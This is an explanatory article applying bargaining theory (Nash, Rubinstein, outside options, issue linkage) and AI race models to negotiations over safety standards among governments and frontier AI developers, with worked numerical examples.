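# Bargaining models of international agreements on AI safety standards

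## What is being negotiated, and between whom?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties whose interests partly agree and partly clash reach a deal, or fail to reach one. Economists apply it to wages and prices, and political scientists apply it to tariffs and arms control. It also applies to safety rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which governments and frontier developers are already negotiating. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A shared safety standard is a rule on testing, security, reporting or pace of development that several developers or countries agree to follow.

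A general wish for safe AI does not produce such a standard on its own. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the economic reason in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which is that a developer pays for its own safety measures while everyone benefits, including its rivals. Each company or country can therefore hope that the others will pay. A common rule prevents this only if the parties accept it, and they will tend to prefer different rules because the same rule costs some of them much more than others.

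### What a standard can require

Most of the worked-out examples come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting state that they assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

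Incident reporting is probably the least demanding thing to ask of a developer. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has two days under the code to tell the EU's AI Office that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Other deadlines run to 15 days, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that updates follow every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days after the matter is resolved. Reporting takes staff time and causes some embarrassment, which the drafters tried to reduce by stating in the code that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

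Testing before release is somewhat more burdensome. Before releasing a new model, a signatory of the code has to identify its large-scale risks, analyse each one, decide whether the result is acceptable and, if it is not, add safeguards and start again. Frontier developers already run many such tests, so the extra burden is mostly documentation, plus the chance that a bad result delays a launch.

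The code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. Independent evaluators need access to an unreleased product, and the developer does not control what they find.

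Security is harder to classify because strong security is expensive and slows down a developer's staff, but the developer also has selfish reasons to want it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the measures expected under the code: barriers against unauthorised network access, protection against insiders, and protection of unreleased model parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the parameters has the model, so theft would hand the developer's product to a competitor.

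The most far-reaching proposals limit computing power or the pace of development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a computation). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed limit. The EU's law presumes that a model poses large-scale risks, and imposes extra duties, at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will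 for it does not exist.

This ranking is rough and varies by company. Paperwork is a greater burden for a small firm than for Google, which is why the code provides for simpler compliance for small companies. A limit on the pace of AI development hurts the leading company more than the company in fourth place, which might even welcome one.

### Three negotiations at once

Governments negotiate with each other about AI. At a Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced a further understanding that no major military operation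 should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of these agreements limits what a company may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

Governments also negotiate with developers. In August 2026 the White House and the leading American AI companies agreed on a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. During the review, even the company's staff may have only limited access to the model. The administration does not plan to publish the text, so Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, could report only the terms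 that sources would disclose. Smaller companies, most of which were not part of the negotiations, worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models.

Developers also negotiate with one another, usually with a government as host. The companies that signed the White House Accord of September 2026 agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported.

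The outcome of one of these negotiations changes what the parties can accept in the others. Suppose an American developer gives up 30 days for a government review. If its Chinese competitors do the same under a deal between Washington and Beijing, the developer loses little of its advantage. Otherwise, as is the case now, it loses up to a month on every release. According to Nolan, the American framework appears to exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so it would not cover the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. The US government wants its companies to be careful at home but also to move quickly against foreign competitors. When Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said that American labs had to keep their lead.

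A developer can therefore have two roles. In the White House Accord it is a signatory. Sundar Pichai signed for Google and Dario Amodei for Anthropic, and either could have declined. No company takes part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, where a developer is a domestic interest, one of the groups whose consent a government needs, or at least finds very useful, before it can deliver what it has promised. This second role is easy to underrate. The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa guessed that Ellsworth Bunker, who negotiated over the Panama Canal for the United States, spent 95 percent of his effort on conflicts inside the US government.

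### The basic terms, by way of a house sale

Two books popularized the field's vocabulary. Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) taught negotiators to ask what they would do if talks failed, which it called their "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) put that question in numerical terms. *International Negotiation* (Bendahmane and McDonald, 1984) includes a talk in which Raiffa explains the method with a classroom exercise about a house.

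The house, near Boston, is a home for about 20 young people with psychological problems. They would like to move somewhere quieter, and a property company wants the land. Raiffa privately tells the student who plays the seller to accept no less than $300,000. The buyer's private instruction is to pay no more than $550,000, because above that price the company can do better elsewhere. These two figures are the parties' reservation outcomes, the worst agreement each would still accept given what it expects without one. The zone of agreement is the set of terms that both prefer to no deal, and here it is $250,000 wide. If the buyer's limit had been $250,000, the zone would have been empty and no amount of skill would have produced a sale. Rowe points out in *More Terms in Negotiation* that that would not change until one of the parties moved a reservation point.

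The zone shows whether a deal is possible but does not determine the price. One pair of students might settle at $325,000 and another, with identical instructions, at $500,000. Some sellers misread their instructions and sold the house for $275,000. Formal bargaining solutions are attempts to identify which point in the zone reasonable parties would choose.

Raiffa deliberately kept the exercise simple. The contract is binding, nobody else has to approve it, the talks are private, and the sale is not linked to any other business. Adding some complications introduces the remaining terms. The seller will sign at $400,000 because selling, and keeping to the contract, is better than keeping the house. This meets the participation condition, which requires that a party do better by joining and following the rules than by staying out. Now suppose the buyer also promises to leave the old trees standing,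 but nobody will check. The compliance condition requires that the buyer do better by keeping the promise than by signing and secretly cutting the trees down. A party can meet the participation condition but fail this one. Finally, suppose the home's trustees have to approve the sale and will not accept less than $450,000. Their approval is ratification, and the win-set is all the deals they would approve. They would reject a deal at $400,000, so the zone of agreement shrinks to between $450,000 and $550,000.

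International talks on AI again involve all of these complications, as well as links to other issues. The September summit that produced the incident channel also extended a trade truce by two months and dealt with tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods and Chinese exports of rare earths. A government may well concede on AI to gain on trade, or the reverse, so an observer who looks only at the AI text will misjudge what the deal was worth to either side.

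### Four kinds of agreement

How much the compliance condition matters depends on the legal form, and four forms are common.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and it reaches companies only through the laws those states then pass. If one state breaks it, the others can demand a remedy or suspend their own obligations, though there is seldom a court that can compel it to comply. The main example is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which had 13 signatories by February 11, 2025, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Signing alone does not oblige a state to carry out the terms.

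A political declaration is not legally binding, and a state that breaks one risks only its reputation. Signing can still have drawbacks that a government will not accept. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the closing declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British spokesman said the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance". ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggests that Britain cared more about staying close to the United States.

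Voluntary commitments are the equivalent for companies. President Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French presidency's communiqué on the Paris Call of November 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI joined, included no timetable or sanctions. A company that breaks such a promise risks bad press and perhaps a harsher law later. Signing the EU code is also optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the EU's AI Act in some other way.

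A technical standard describes in detail how to do something properly, and by itself it obliges no one. It gains force when a law, a contract or a large customer refers to it. The British government wrote a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI as a basis for a future global standard, according to its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. Such a standard could then gain force through the EU code, whose signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same ground as the code.

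### What a model needs to know

A bargaining model of any of these agreements needs a list of the parties. The modeller has to decide whether a company such as OpenAI is a party itself or one of the interests that shape what the US government can accept. The model also needs the payoffs each party receives while there is no agreement, which theorists call the disagreement point. In the house example, these were what the seller got from living in the old building and what the buyer could get from other plots of land.

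A bargaining model also needs to specify the feasible terms. With a single issue such as price, one side's gain is the other's loss. When Raiffa's students played a police union and a city bargaining over pay, holidays and patrol cars together, some pairs reached contracts that were better for both sides than those of other pairs. A safety standard also has many parts, so there is room to trade concessions on some parts for gains on others.

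Feasibility also depends on what the parties can check. In the East–West talks on troop cuts in Central Europe, the West proposed a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance, and the talks then stalled over how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact already had. A former colleague asked the American negotiator Jonathan Dean why the West insisted on agreeing on the existing number when it needed a ceiling and a way to check it afterwards. A limit on AI training may not allow the parties to skip the initial count. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would find existing chips, because a hidden stock could be used to train a forbidden model.

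## How does a model find the range of possible agreements?

The smallest useful model has two parties negotiating over one number. Suppose a government and a frontier developer are negotiating a safety standard, and a single stringency score, s, summarizes its requirements, from testing to outside evaluation. The score runs from 0, which means no requirements, to 10, which would stop most releases. An agreement is worth 6 to the developer, perhaps because it brings legal certainty and binds competitors too, and each point of stringency reduces that value by 1. The developer therefore gains 6 − s relative to no agreement. The government values each point of stringency at 1 but loses 2 to staff time and political effort under any agreement, so it gains s − 2 relative to no agreement. These numbers are illustrative.

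The developer will refuse anything above 6 and the government anything below 2, so the zone of agreement runs from 2 to 6. The two gains add up to 4 everywhere in the zone. This total is the surplus, and the choice of s only divides it. At s = 5, for example, the developer gets 1 and the government gets 3. At either end of the zone, one side gains nothing. That side may prefer to walk away to avoid the risk and effort of a deal, according to the negotiation primer in *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI negotiators. In practice, the zone is therefore a little narrower than 2 to 6.

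### Nash's solution

Economists long doubted that theory could predict which point in the zone the parties would choose. Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, thought the choice depended on the bargainers' psychology, according to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that a few assumptions are enough to single out one point. He supposed that both parties are highly rational, fully know each other's preferences and bargain equally well.

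Nash measured each party's satisfaction in utility, a scale that ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. If an agreement has a utility of 2 for some party, that party would be just as happy with a coin toss between outcomes worth 0 and 4. The unit is arbitrary, as with degrees of temperature, and Nash put the zero at the outcome in which the parties do not cooperate. He then set conditions (axioms) for a solution. It should be efficient, which means that no other available terms are better for both parties. It should be symmetric, which means that the parties gain equally if swapping them would not change the set of possible payoffs. It should also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that if the parties would choose certain terms from a wide range of possibilities, they should choose the same terms from any narrower range that still includes them.

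Only the point at which the product of the two gains is largest satisfies all the axioms. In the example, the product is (6 − s)(s − 2). It equals 3 at s = 3, 4 at s = 4, and 3 again at s = 5. Its slope is 8 − 2s, which is zero at s = 4, so Nash's solution is a stringency of 4, which gives each side a gain of 2.

The example is symmetric enough that efficiency and symmetry alone would give this answer. The product matters when the possible payoffs are asymmetric. To prove that the product rule holds there too, Nash chooses the units of utility so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). The parties could always settle by lottery, so any point on a straight line between two possible payoffs is also possible. No possible pair of gains can therefore add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a pair would raise the product. This means the whole set of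 payoffs fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has (1, 1) at the middle of its outer edge. By efficiency and symmetry, (1, 1) is the solution for the square, and by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is also the solution for the smaller set inside it.

This is a prediction about rational bargainers, not a rule of fairness. If everything about the agreement matters twice as much to the developer, its gain becomes 12 − 2s. The product of the two gains doubles at every value of s, so it still peaks at s = 4, where the developer now gains 4 and the government 2. An arbitrator who wanted equal gains would set s at about 4.7. Attitudes to risk, however, change the prediction. If the government is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of s − 2, the solution falls to about 3.3, because a cautious party gives something up to make sure of a deal.

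### Moving the disagreement point

So far, each party has received zero while there is no agreement. If the developer launches a product that the standard would restrict and earns an extra 1.5 from it while the talks continue, its disagreement payoff rises to 1.5. It will then refuse any standard above 4.5, since 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, so the zone shrinks to between 2 and 4.5. The expression to maximise becomes (4.5 − s)(s − 2), which peaks at s = 3.25. The developer ends up with 2.75 instead of 2, even though it gives up the extra income when it signs.

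Each extra point in the developer's disagreement payoff lowers the agreed stringency by half a point, and each extra point in the government's raises it by half a point. This continues until the extra payoffs use up the surplus of 4. If the developer's disagreement payoff is 4.5, the developer would accept nothing stricter than 1.5, but the government needs at least 2, so the zone of possible agreement is empty.

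Zones of the same width can lead to different outcomes. If a court forbids any standard above 5, the zone narrows to between 2 and 5, but Nash's solution stays at 4 because the parties would not have chosen the forbidden terms anyway. If the zone instead runs from 2 to 5 because the developer's disagreement payoff has risen to 1, the solution is 3.5. Some theorists find it implausible that the court's ruling should make no difference, since it removes the government's best outcomes. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in which each side gains in proportion to the largest gain available to it. Under the court's limit, their rule gives about 3.7.

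Because the disagreement point affects the terms of a deal, each party has a reason to improve its own no-deal position or worsen the other side's. Nash extended his model in 1953 so that each side begins by threatening what it will do if the talks fail. Binmore and colleagues caution in their survey that this version means little unless the parties have to carry out their threats. Between two governments, failing to reach a deal may be bad for both. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats the disagreement point as a race in which each country presses on with its AI programme.

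### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes bargaining as a series of offers, refusals and delays, all of which Nash's 1950 model leaves out. One party proposes a division of the surplus. The other party either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own proposal one round later, and this can go on for ever. Each party values a gain in the next round at only a fraction δ (delta) of the same gain now, so both lose from delay. A party with a δ of 0.9 loses a tenth of the value with each round and a party with a δ of 0.8 loses a fifth, so a higher δ means more patience.

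Suppose the developer has a δ of 0.9, the government has a δ of 0.8, and the developer proposes first. Let x be the gain the developer keeps when it proposes, and y the gain the government keeps when it proposes. The government will accept any offer at least as good as refusing, which is worth 0.8y to it today. The developer therefore offers exactly 0.8y and keeps x = 4 − 0.8y. The same reasoning on the government's turn gives y = 4 − 0.9x. Solving the two equations gives x = 2.86 and y = 1.43, so s is 6 − 2.86, or about 3.14. The first proposer's share of the surplus is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own patience and δ₂ is the other side's. Here the developer's share is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%.

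The government accepts this at once and receives 1.14. It could get 1.43 by refusing and making the next proposal, but it would have to wait a round, and at its rate of impatience 1.43 next round is worth 1.14 now. Both sides know that the developer loses less from a delay, which gives the developer more bargaining power even though nobody actually waits. If the two parties exchanged their levels of patience, the developer's share would drop to 36% and s would rise to 4.57.

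Making the first offer also helps. If the government had gone first, s would have been 3.43. This advantage fades as the time between offers shrinks, and s approaches about 3.28 whichever party goes first. If the parties are equally patient, s approaches 4, which is Nash's solution. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, established this connection between the two models and showed that it also holds when the parties do not mind waiting but fear that the talks will collapse. A 10% chance of collapse after each refusal has much the same effect as a δ of 0.9.

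A party can sometimes make itself more patient. Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who got Britain's Coal Board to build up a year's stock of coal before a confrontation with the miners' union. Wealth also makes a party more patient, so Muthoo expects rich countries to do better than poor ones in trade talks. In talks on AI, a government that has promised a signing ceremony at next month's summit is impatient, as is a developer that cannot release a finished model until the rules are clear.

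The figure of 3.14 depends on the assumption that each round of delay reduces a party's gain by a fraction. If each party instead loses a fixed amount per round, the party with the smaller loss takes all or nearly all of the surplus, according to the survey by Binmore and colleagues. Suppose the developer proposes first. If it loses 0.1 per round and the government loses 0.2, s falls to 2. If the losses are reversed, s is 5.9. So a difference of 0.1 in the loss per round can move the agreement from one end of the zone to the other.

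The model also works only if the parties can adjust their offers finely. If s could take only whole-number values, then with the same patience of 0.9 and 0.8, every value from 2 to 6 would be a possible equilibrium. A party could hold out for its preferred number because it would lose less by refusing an offer than by conceding a whole point. Binmore and colleagues judge that such coarse choices are unusual in practice. Safety standards may well be an exception, since deadlines for incident reports come in whole days, and the limits on training runs in the EU's law and in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues are powers of ten.

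### When the option to leave matters

In the Nash example, the developer received its extra 1.5 while the talks continued. Muthoo calls this an inside option, as opposed to an outside option, which a party gets only by ending the negotiation for good. Suppose instead the developer can get 1.5 only by moving its headquarters to a country with no such standard. Suppose also the parties are equally patient and exchange offers quickly, so they were about to agree on s = 4, which gives each of them 2.

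The developer now threatens to leave unless the government accepts a looser standard. The government can ignore the threat because the developer would get 1.5 by leaving and 2 by staying, so stringency remains at 4. If leaving were worth 3, the threat would be credible, and the government would have to offer the developer 3 but no more. The parties would then settle at s = 3, where the developer gets 3 and the government 1. This result is an instance of the outside-option principle, which says that an option to leave matters only if it is better than what the party would get by staying. Theorists trace the principle to the 1986 article by Binmore and colleagues and related work from the same years. In Muthoo's example, an employee who earns £65,001 gains nothing by showing the boss an offer of £65,000.

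The same payoff therefore leads to different forecasts, depending on when the developer receives it.

| Developer's payoff without this agreement | Agreed s if it gets this during the talks | Agreed s if it has to leave to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4.5 | No agreement | No agreement |

Economists have often used the value of leaving the talks as the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call this naive, and their laboratory results fitted the outside-option principle better. In talks on a safety standard, a developer's revenue from models it keeps selling during the talks is part of its disagreement payoff (the middle column of the table), while the value of relocating or withdrawing from a market is an outside option (the right column).

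In an intermediate case, an outside event such as an election or a scandal can end the talks. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues includes a formula for this case. If a party would receive b after a collapse and nothing while the talks continue, its effective disagreement payoff is λb/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which collapses occur and ρ is the rate at which the party discounts the future. Suppose b is 1.5 for the developer and zero for the government, and both discount at the same rate. Then s is close to 3.25 if collapse is a much greater worry than delay, about 3.6 if λ equals ρ, and close to 4 if delay is the much greater worry.

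A government, unlike a company, can legislate. Suppose it could impose a stringency of 5, worth 3 to it before subtracting the burden of drafting, litigation and lost cooperation. If that burden is 1.5, the law is worth only 1.5, less than the 2 the government expects from the talks, so its threat to legislate isn't credible. If the burden is only 0.5, the law is worth 2.5 and the developer has to concede s = 4.5. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) adds an option of this kind to Rubinstein's game, but there neither side knows how large a burden the other would bear in imposing a settlement.

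The principle also assumes that the outside option has a fixed value, but a developer that wants to move to another country may first have to negotiate terms with that country's government. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who has one indivisible good and must bargain with each of two possible buyers. In the stringency example, the seller corresponds to the developer and the buyers to two governments. An agreement with the first government would create a surplus of 4, an agreement with the second would create a surplus of 3, and the developer can choose only one. The outside-option principle predicts that the developer will sign with the first government and gain 3, so s = 3. Abreu and Manea prove that, when the parties are patient, the developer could gain anything from 2 to 4, so s could be anywhere in that range.

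The developer does badly if everyone expects it to return to the same government after a failed round, because the two governments then hardly compete. It gets a better deal if the first government fears that refusing will lead to long, fruitless talks between the developer and the second. Abreu and Manea recover the usual prediction by ruling out both patterns. They require that a failed round not greatly raise a buyer's relative chance of a deal, and that the seller never open talks hoping they will fail. These conditions seem reasonable for most negotiations. The comparison with AI is loose in another respect, since a developer can agree to standards with several governments at once. It fits best when the developer has something it can place in only one country, such as its headquarters.

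### Linking a second issue

When the zone is empty, negotiators can try adding another issue. Nash's 1950 article gives an example. Bill and Jack have no money but can barter their belongings. Jack owns a pen that is worth 1 to him and 10 to Bill. If they could discuss only the pen, Jack would have no reason to hand it over. In Nash's solution, Jack gives Bill the pen, a toy and a knife and receives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

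Political scientists call this issue linkage, which Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, defines as negotiating several issues at the same time for joint settlement. It can create a zone even with the developer whose disagreement payoff was 4.5, which would accept no more than 1.5 when the government needed at least 2. Suppose the government adds access to a supply of scarce chips, which is worth 2 to the developer and lowers the government's payoff by 0.5. The developer now gains 8 − s and will accept anything up to 3.5. The government gains s − 2.5 and needs at least 2.5. The zone runs from 2.5 to 3.5, and Nash's solution is 3. Linkage works here because the chips add 1.5 more to the developer's payoff than they take from the government's, which exceeds the original gap of 0.5 between what the developer would accept and what the government needed. Market access, such as the right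 to bid for public contracts, would work in the same way.

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius 1983) uses a range of international cases to show that adding issues may create or enlarge a zone of agreement but may also shrink or destroy one. Take the developer with a disagreement payoff of 1.5 and a zone from 2 to 4.5. Suppose the government insists on a rule about where the developer stores its data, which lowers the developer's payoff by 4 and raises the government's by only 1. The developer will then accept no more than 0.5, while the government needs at least 1, so they can't agree on a standard that both wanted. In such cases, the parties may do better to remove an issue from the negotiation.

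Some evidence suggests that linkage helps in practice. Poast compared European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, including failed ones, which most earlier work had left out. He matched talks in which a state offered linkage with similar talks in which no state did. An offer to add economic terms to a military alliance raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. But matching can correct only for differences that historians have recorded, and states may offer trade concessions mainly when they already expect the talks to succeed.

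Chips are the obvious candidate for linkage between the United States and China. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced American chips hours before Treasury Secretary Bessent left for the Shenzhen meetings. His agenda there included safety protocols and standards for testing advanced models. In principle, the United States could relax the chip rules in return for a stricter standard. But this trade creates a range of possible agreements only if China values access to the chips more than the United States values withholding it, and two countries competing for the same lead may value it about equally.

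The chips that Washington already allows China to buy may be worth too little to China to be useful in a trade. After the summit, Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it was building its own industry, The Straits Times reported. Washington would also lose more by giving up chips that China wants more. The tighter rules may make more sense as an attempt to worsen China's disagreement point than as the start of a trade. The chip limits stayed in place after the summit.

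### What the models assume

All the calculations above assume that the parties know each other's payoffs. If a government does not know whether leaving is worth 1.5 or 3 to the developer, it cannot tell whether the developer is bluffing, and the talks may fail even though the zone of possible agreement is wide.

The models also treat a signed deal as binding. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two governments each prefer a joint pause in AI development to a race, so a zone of agreement exists. But each would do even better by advancing while the other pauses, so without enforcement both advance and end up in the race.

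Modellers also assume that each party has a single set of preferences. Sebenius gives the usual warning about this assumption in his own analysis, and the American position on chips illustrates the problem. A modeller who gives the United States one payoff for chip access has to decide whose preferences that payoff reflects. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bessent had pushed for the new restrictions for months, while other advisers were sceptical of commercial warfare against Beijing and President Trump was wary of upsetting a détente with Xi Jinping.

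The results that predict a unique agreement are for two parties. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues describes an example, credited to Avner Shaked, in which three players take turns proposing a division that both of the others must accept. If δ is at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium. Six companies negotiating a common standard would face at least as much indeterminacy. Theorists can restore a unique answer by assuming that players' strategies never depend on what happened earlier in the talks, but Binmore and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify even with two players.

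## What would governments get without an agreement?

Without a safety agreement, a government whose companies build frontier models will usually be in a race with its rivals. Its reservation outcome is what it expects from that race. A government that expects to win safely will want a lot in return for slowing down, while one that expects a disaster may accept quite poor terms.

### The first race model

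Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman laid the groundwork for this subject in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, several competitors race to build the first AI that would transform the world. Each competitor has a capability, which is how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Safety slows a competitor down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The competitor with the highest score wins, but if there is a disaster, everyone gets zero.

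Suppose two competitors each care only about winning safely, and one leads by 0.3 in capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its rival can win by dropping to just under 0.5. The leader then has to cut its safety slightly to get back in front, the rival cuts again, and they continue until the rival's safety level is zero and the leader's is 0.3. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of only 0.1, the chance would be 90%.

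The competitors can make such exact cuts only because they know each other's capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely. A competitor that cannot see its rival's position does not know how large a cut would put it ahead, but it knows that every cut makes its own victory less safe. Governments that exchange information about AI therefore have a reason to share accident reports and testing methods but to be more careful about revealing their progress.

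In this example, a disaster and coming second are both worth zero to a competitor. A government that fears extinction more than defeat would have less reason to race.

### Racing or pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or to race towards artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work. The model allows a disaster to be worse for a state than losing the race. The paper argues that a ban on superintelligence until it is safe can be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

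The capability gap, Δ (delta), is the lead of the stronger country (the frontrunner) over the weaker one (the laggard). It combines computing power, research progress and economic size. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, when the winner takes all. A safe win is worth 1 to a country and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the same scale, so C = 3 means that losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. Both countries suffer this harm, whichever of them causes it.

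Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), stands for how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. In the equations, it determines how reliably the leading country wins. When both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap between them. If σ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.14, the frontrunner has about an 80% chance of winning. One of the two countries always wins in this model, so it leaves out the possibility that neither can build superintelligence.

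A country that pauses has a safety level of 1, which means no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% risk if it wins. Roussel and colleagues draw this figure from surveys of AI researchers. Among more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more, although the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5%. In return for this risk, a country that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 on the capability gap scale.

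Suppose the two countries are level, the winner takes all and σ is 0.1. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause or both race. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. The formulas in the paper's appendix give a country these expected payoffs.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Both race | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
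| 3 | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −0.53 | −1.04 |

At a cost of 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28, although both would prefer the 0.50 from a joint pause, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 3, each country does best by copying its rival, so either a joint pause or a race would last once it began. At a cost of 10, pausing is slightly better even if the rival races.

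### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues derive the exact cost at which a country changes its choice. Let q be the country's chance of losing when both countries choose alike, s the safety level of a racing country, and B the boost from racing, which equals (1 − s)/σ. If its rival pauses, the country does best to pause when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

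C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

With a winner-takes-all race and σ at 0.1, the first threshold is about 5.2q − 1 and the second about 19.7q − 1. The second is much higher because pausing alone achieves little. When one of two equal countries pauses, the overall risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the other country keeps racing and will probably win. The pausing country also gives up most of its own chance of winning.

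Both thresholds rise with q, so a laggard must fear disaster more than a frontrunner does before it will stop. This leaves four possible worlds. In *Preemption*, both countries race. In *Trust*, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races to overtake it. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. For the same values of W and σ, the thresholds are as follows.

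| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust or Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | Trust, 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 60% | C below 2.1 | Trust, 2.1 to 6.9 | C above 6.9 |
| 80% | C below 2.9 | Subversion, 2.9 to 3.1 | C above 3.1 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | Subversion, 1.0 to 3.7 | C above 3.7 |

Trust disappears once the frontrunner's chance of winning passes about 79%. A pause is easier to sustain when victory is less valuable. If W, the value of victory, falls from 1 to 0.7, the minimum cost at which two equal countries can sustain a joint pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

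### Where a zone of agreement exists

In this model, a joint race is always worse for both countries than a joint pause. Racing together leaves each country's chance of winning unchanged and adds a 15% risk of disaster. In the appendix's formula, the payoff from a joint race is 0.85 times the payoff from a joint pause, minus 0.15C. So there is a zone of agreement whenever the two countries would otherwise race, even in Preemption.

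The worlds differ in whether the agreement would hold. In Preemption, both countries meet the participation condition, but at least one fails the compliance condition. In the table of payoffs, with C at 1, a country that breaks the pause in secret raises its payoff from 0.50 to 0.57. Two such governments would need inspections or penalties, and *Agreements Have a Clock* studies this problem. In Trust, the governments lack only confidence in each other. Breaking the pause lowers the payoff from 0.50 to 0.33 when C is 3, so each government would keep its word if it were confident that the other would. In Safe Harmony, the countries pause without an agreement, so signing one changes nothing.

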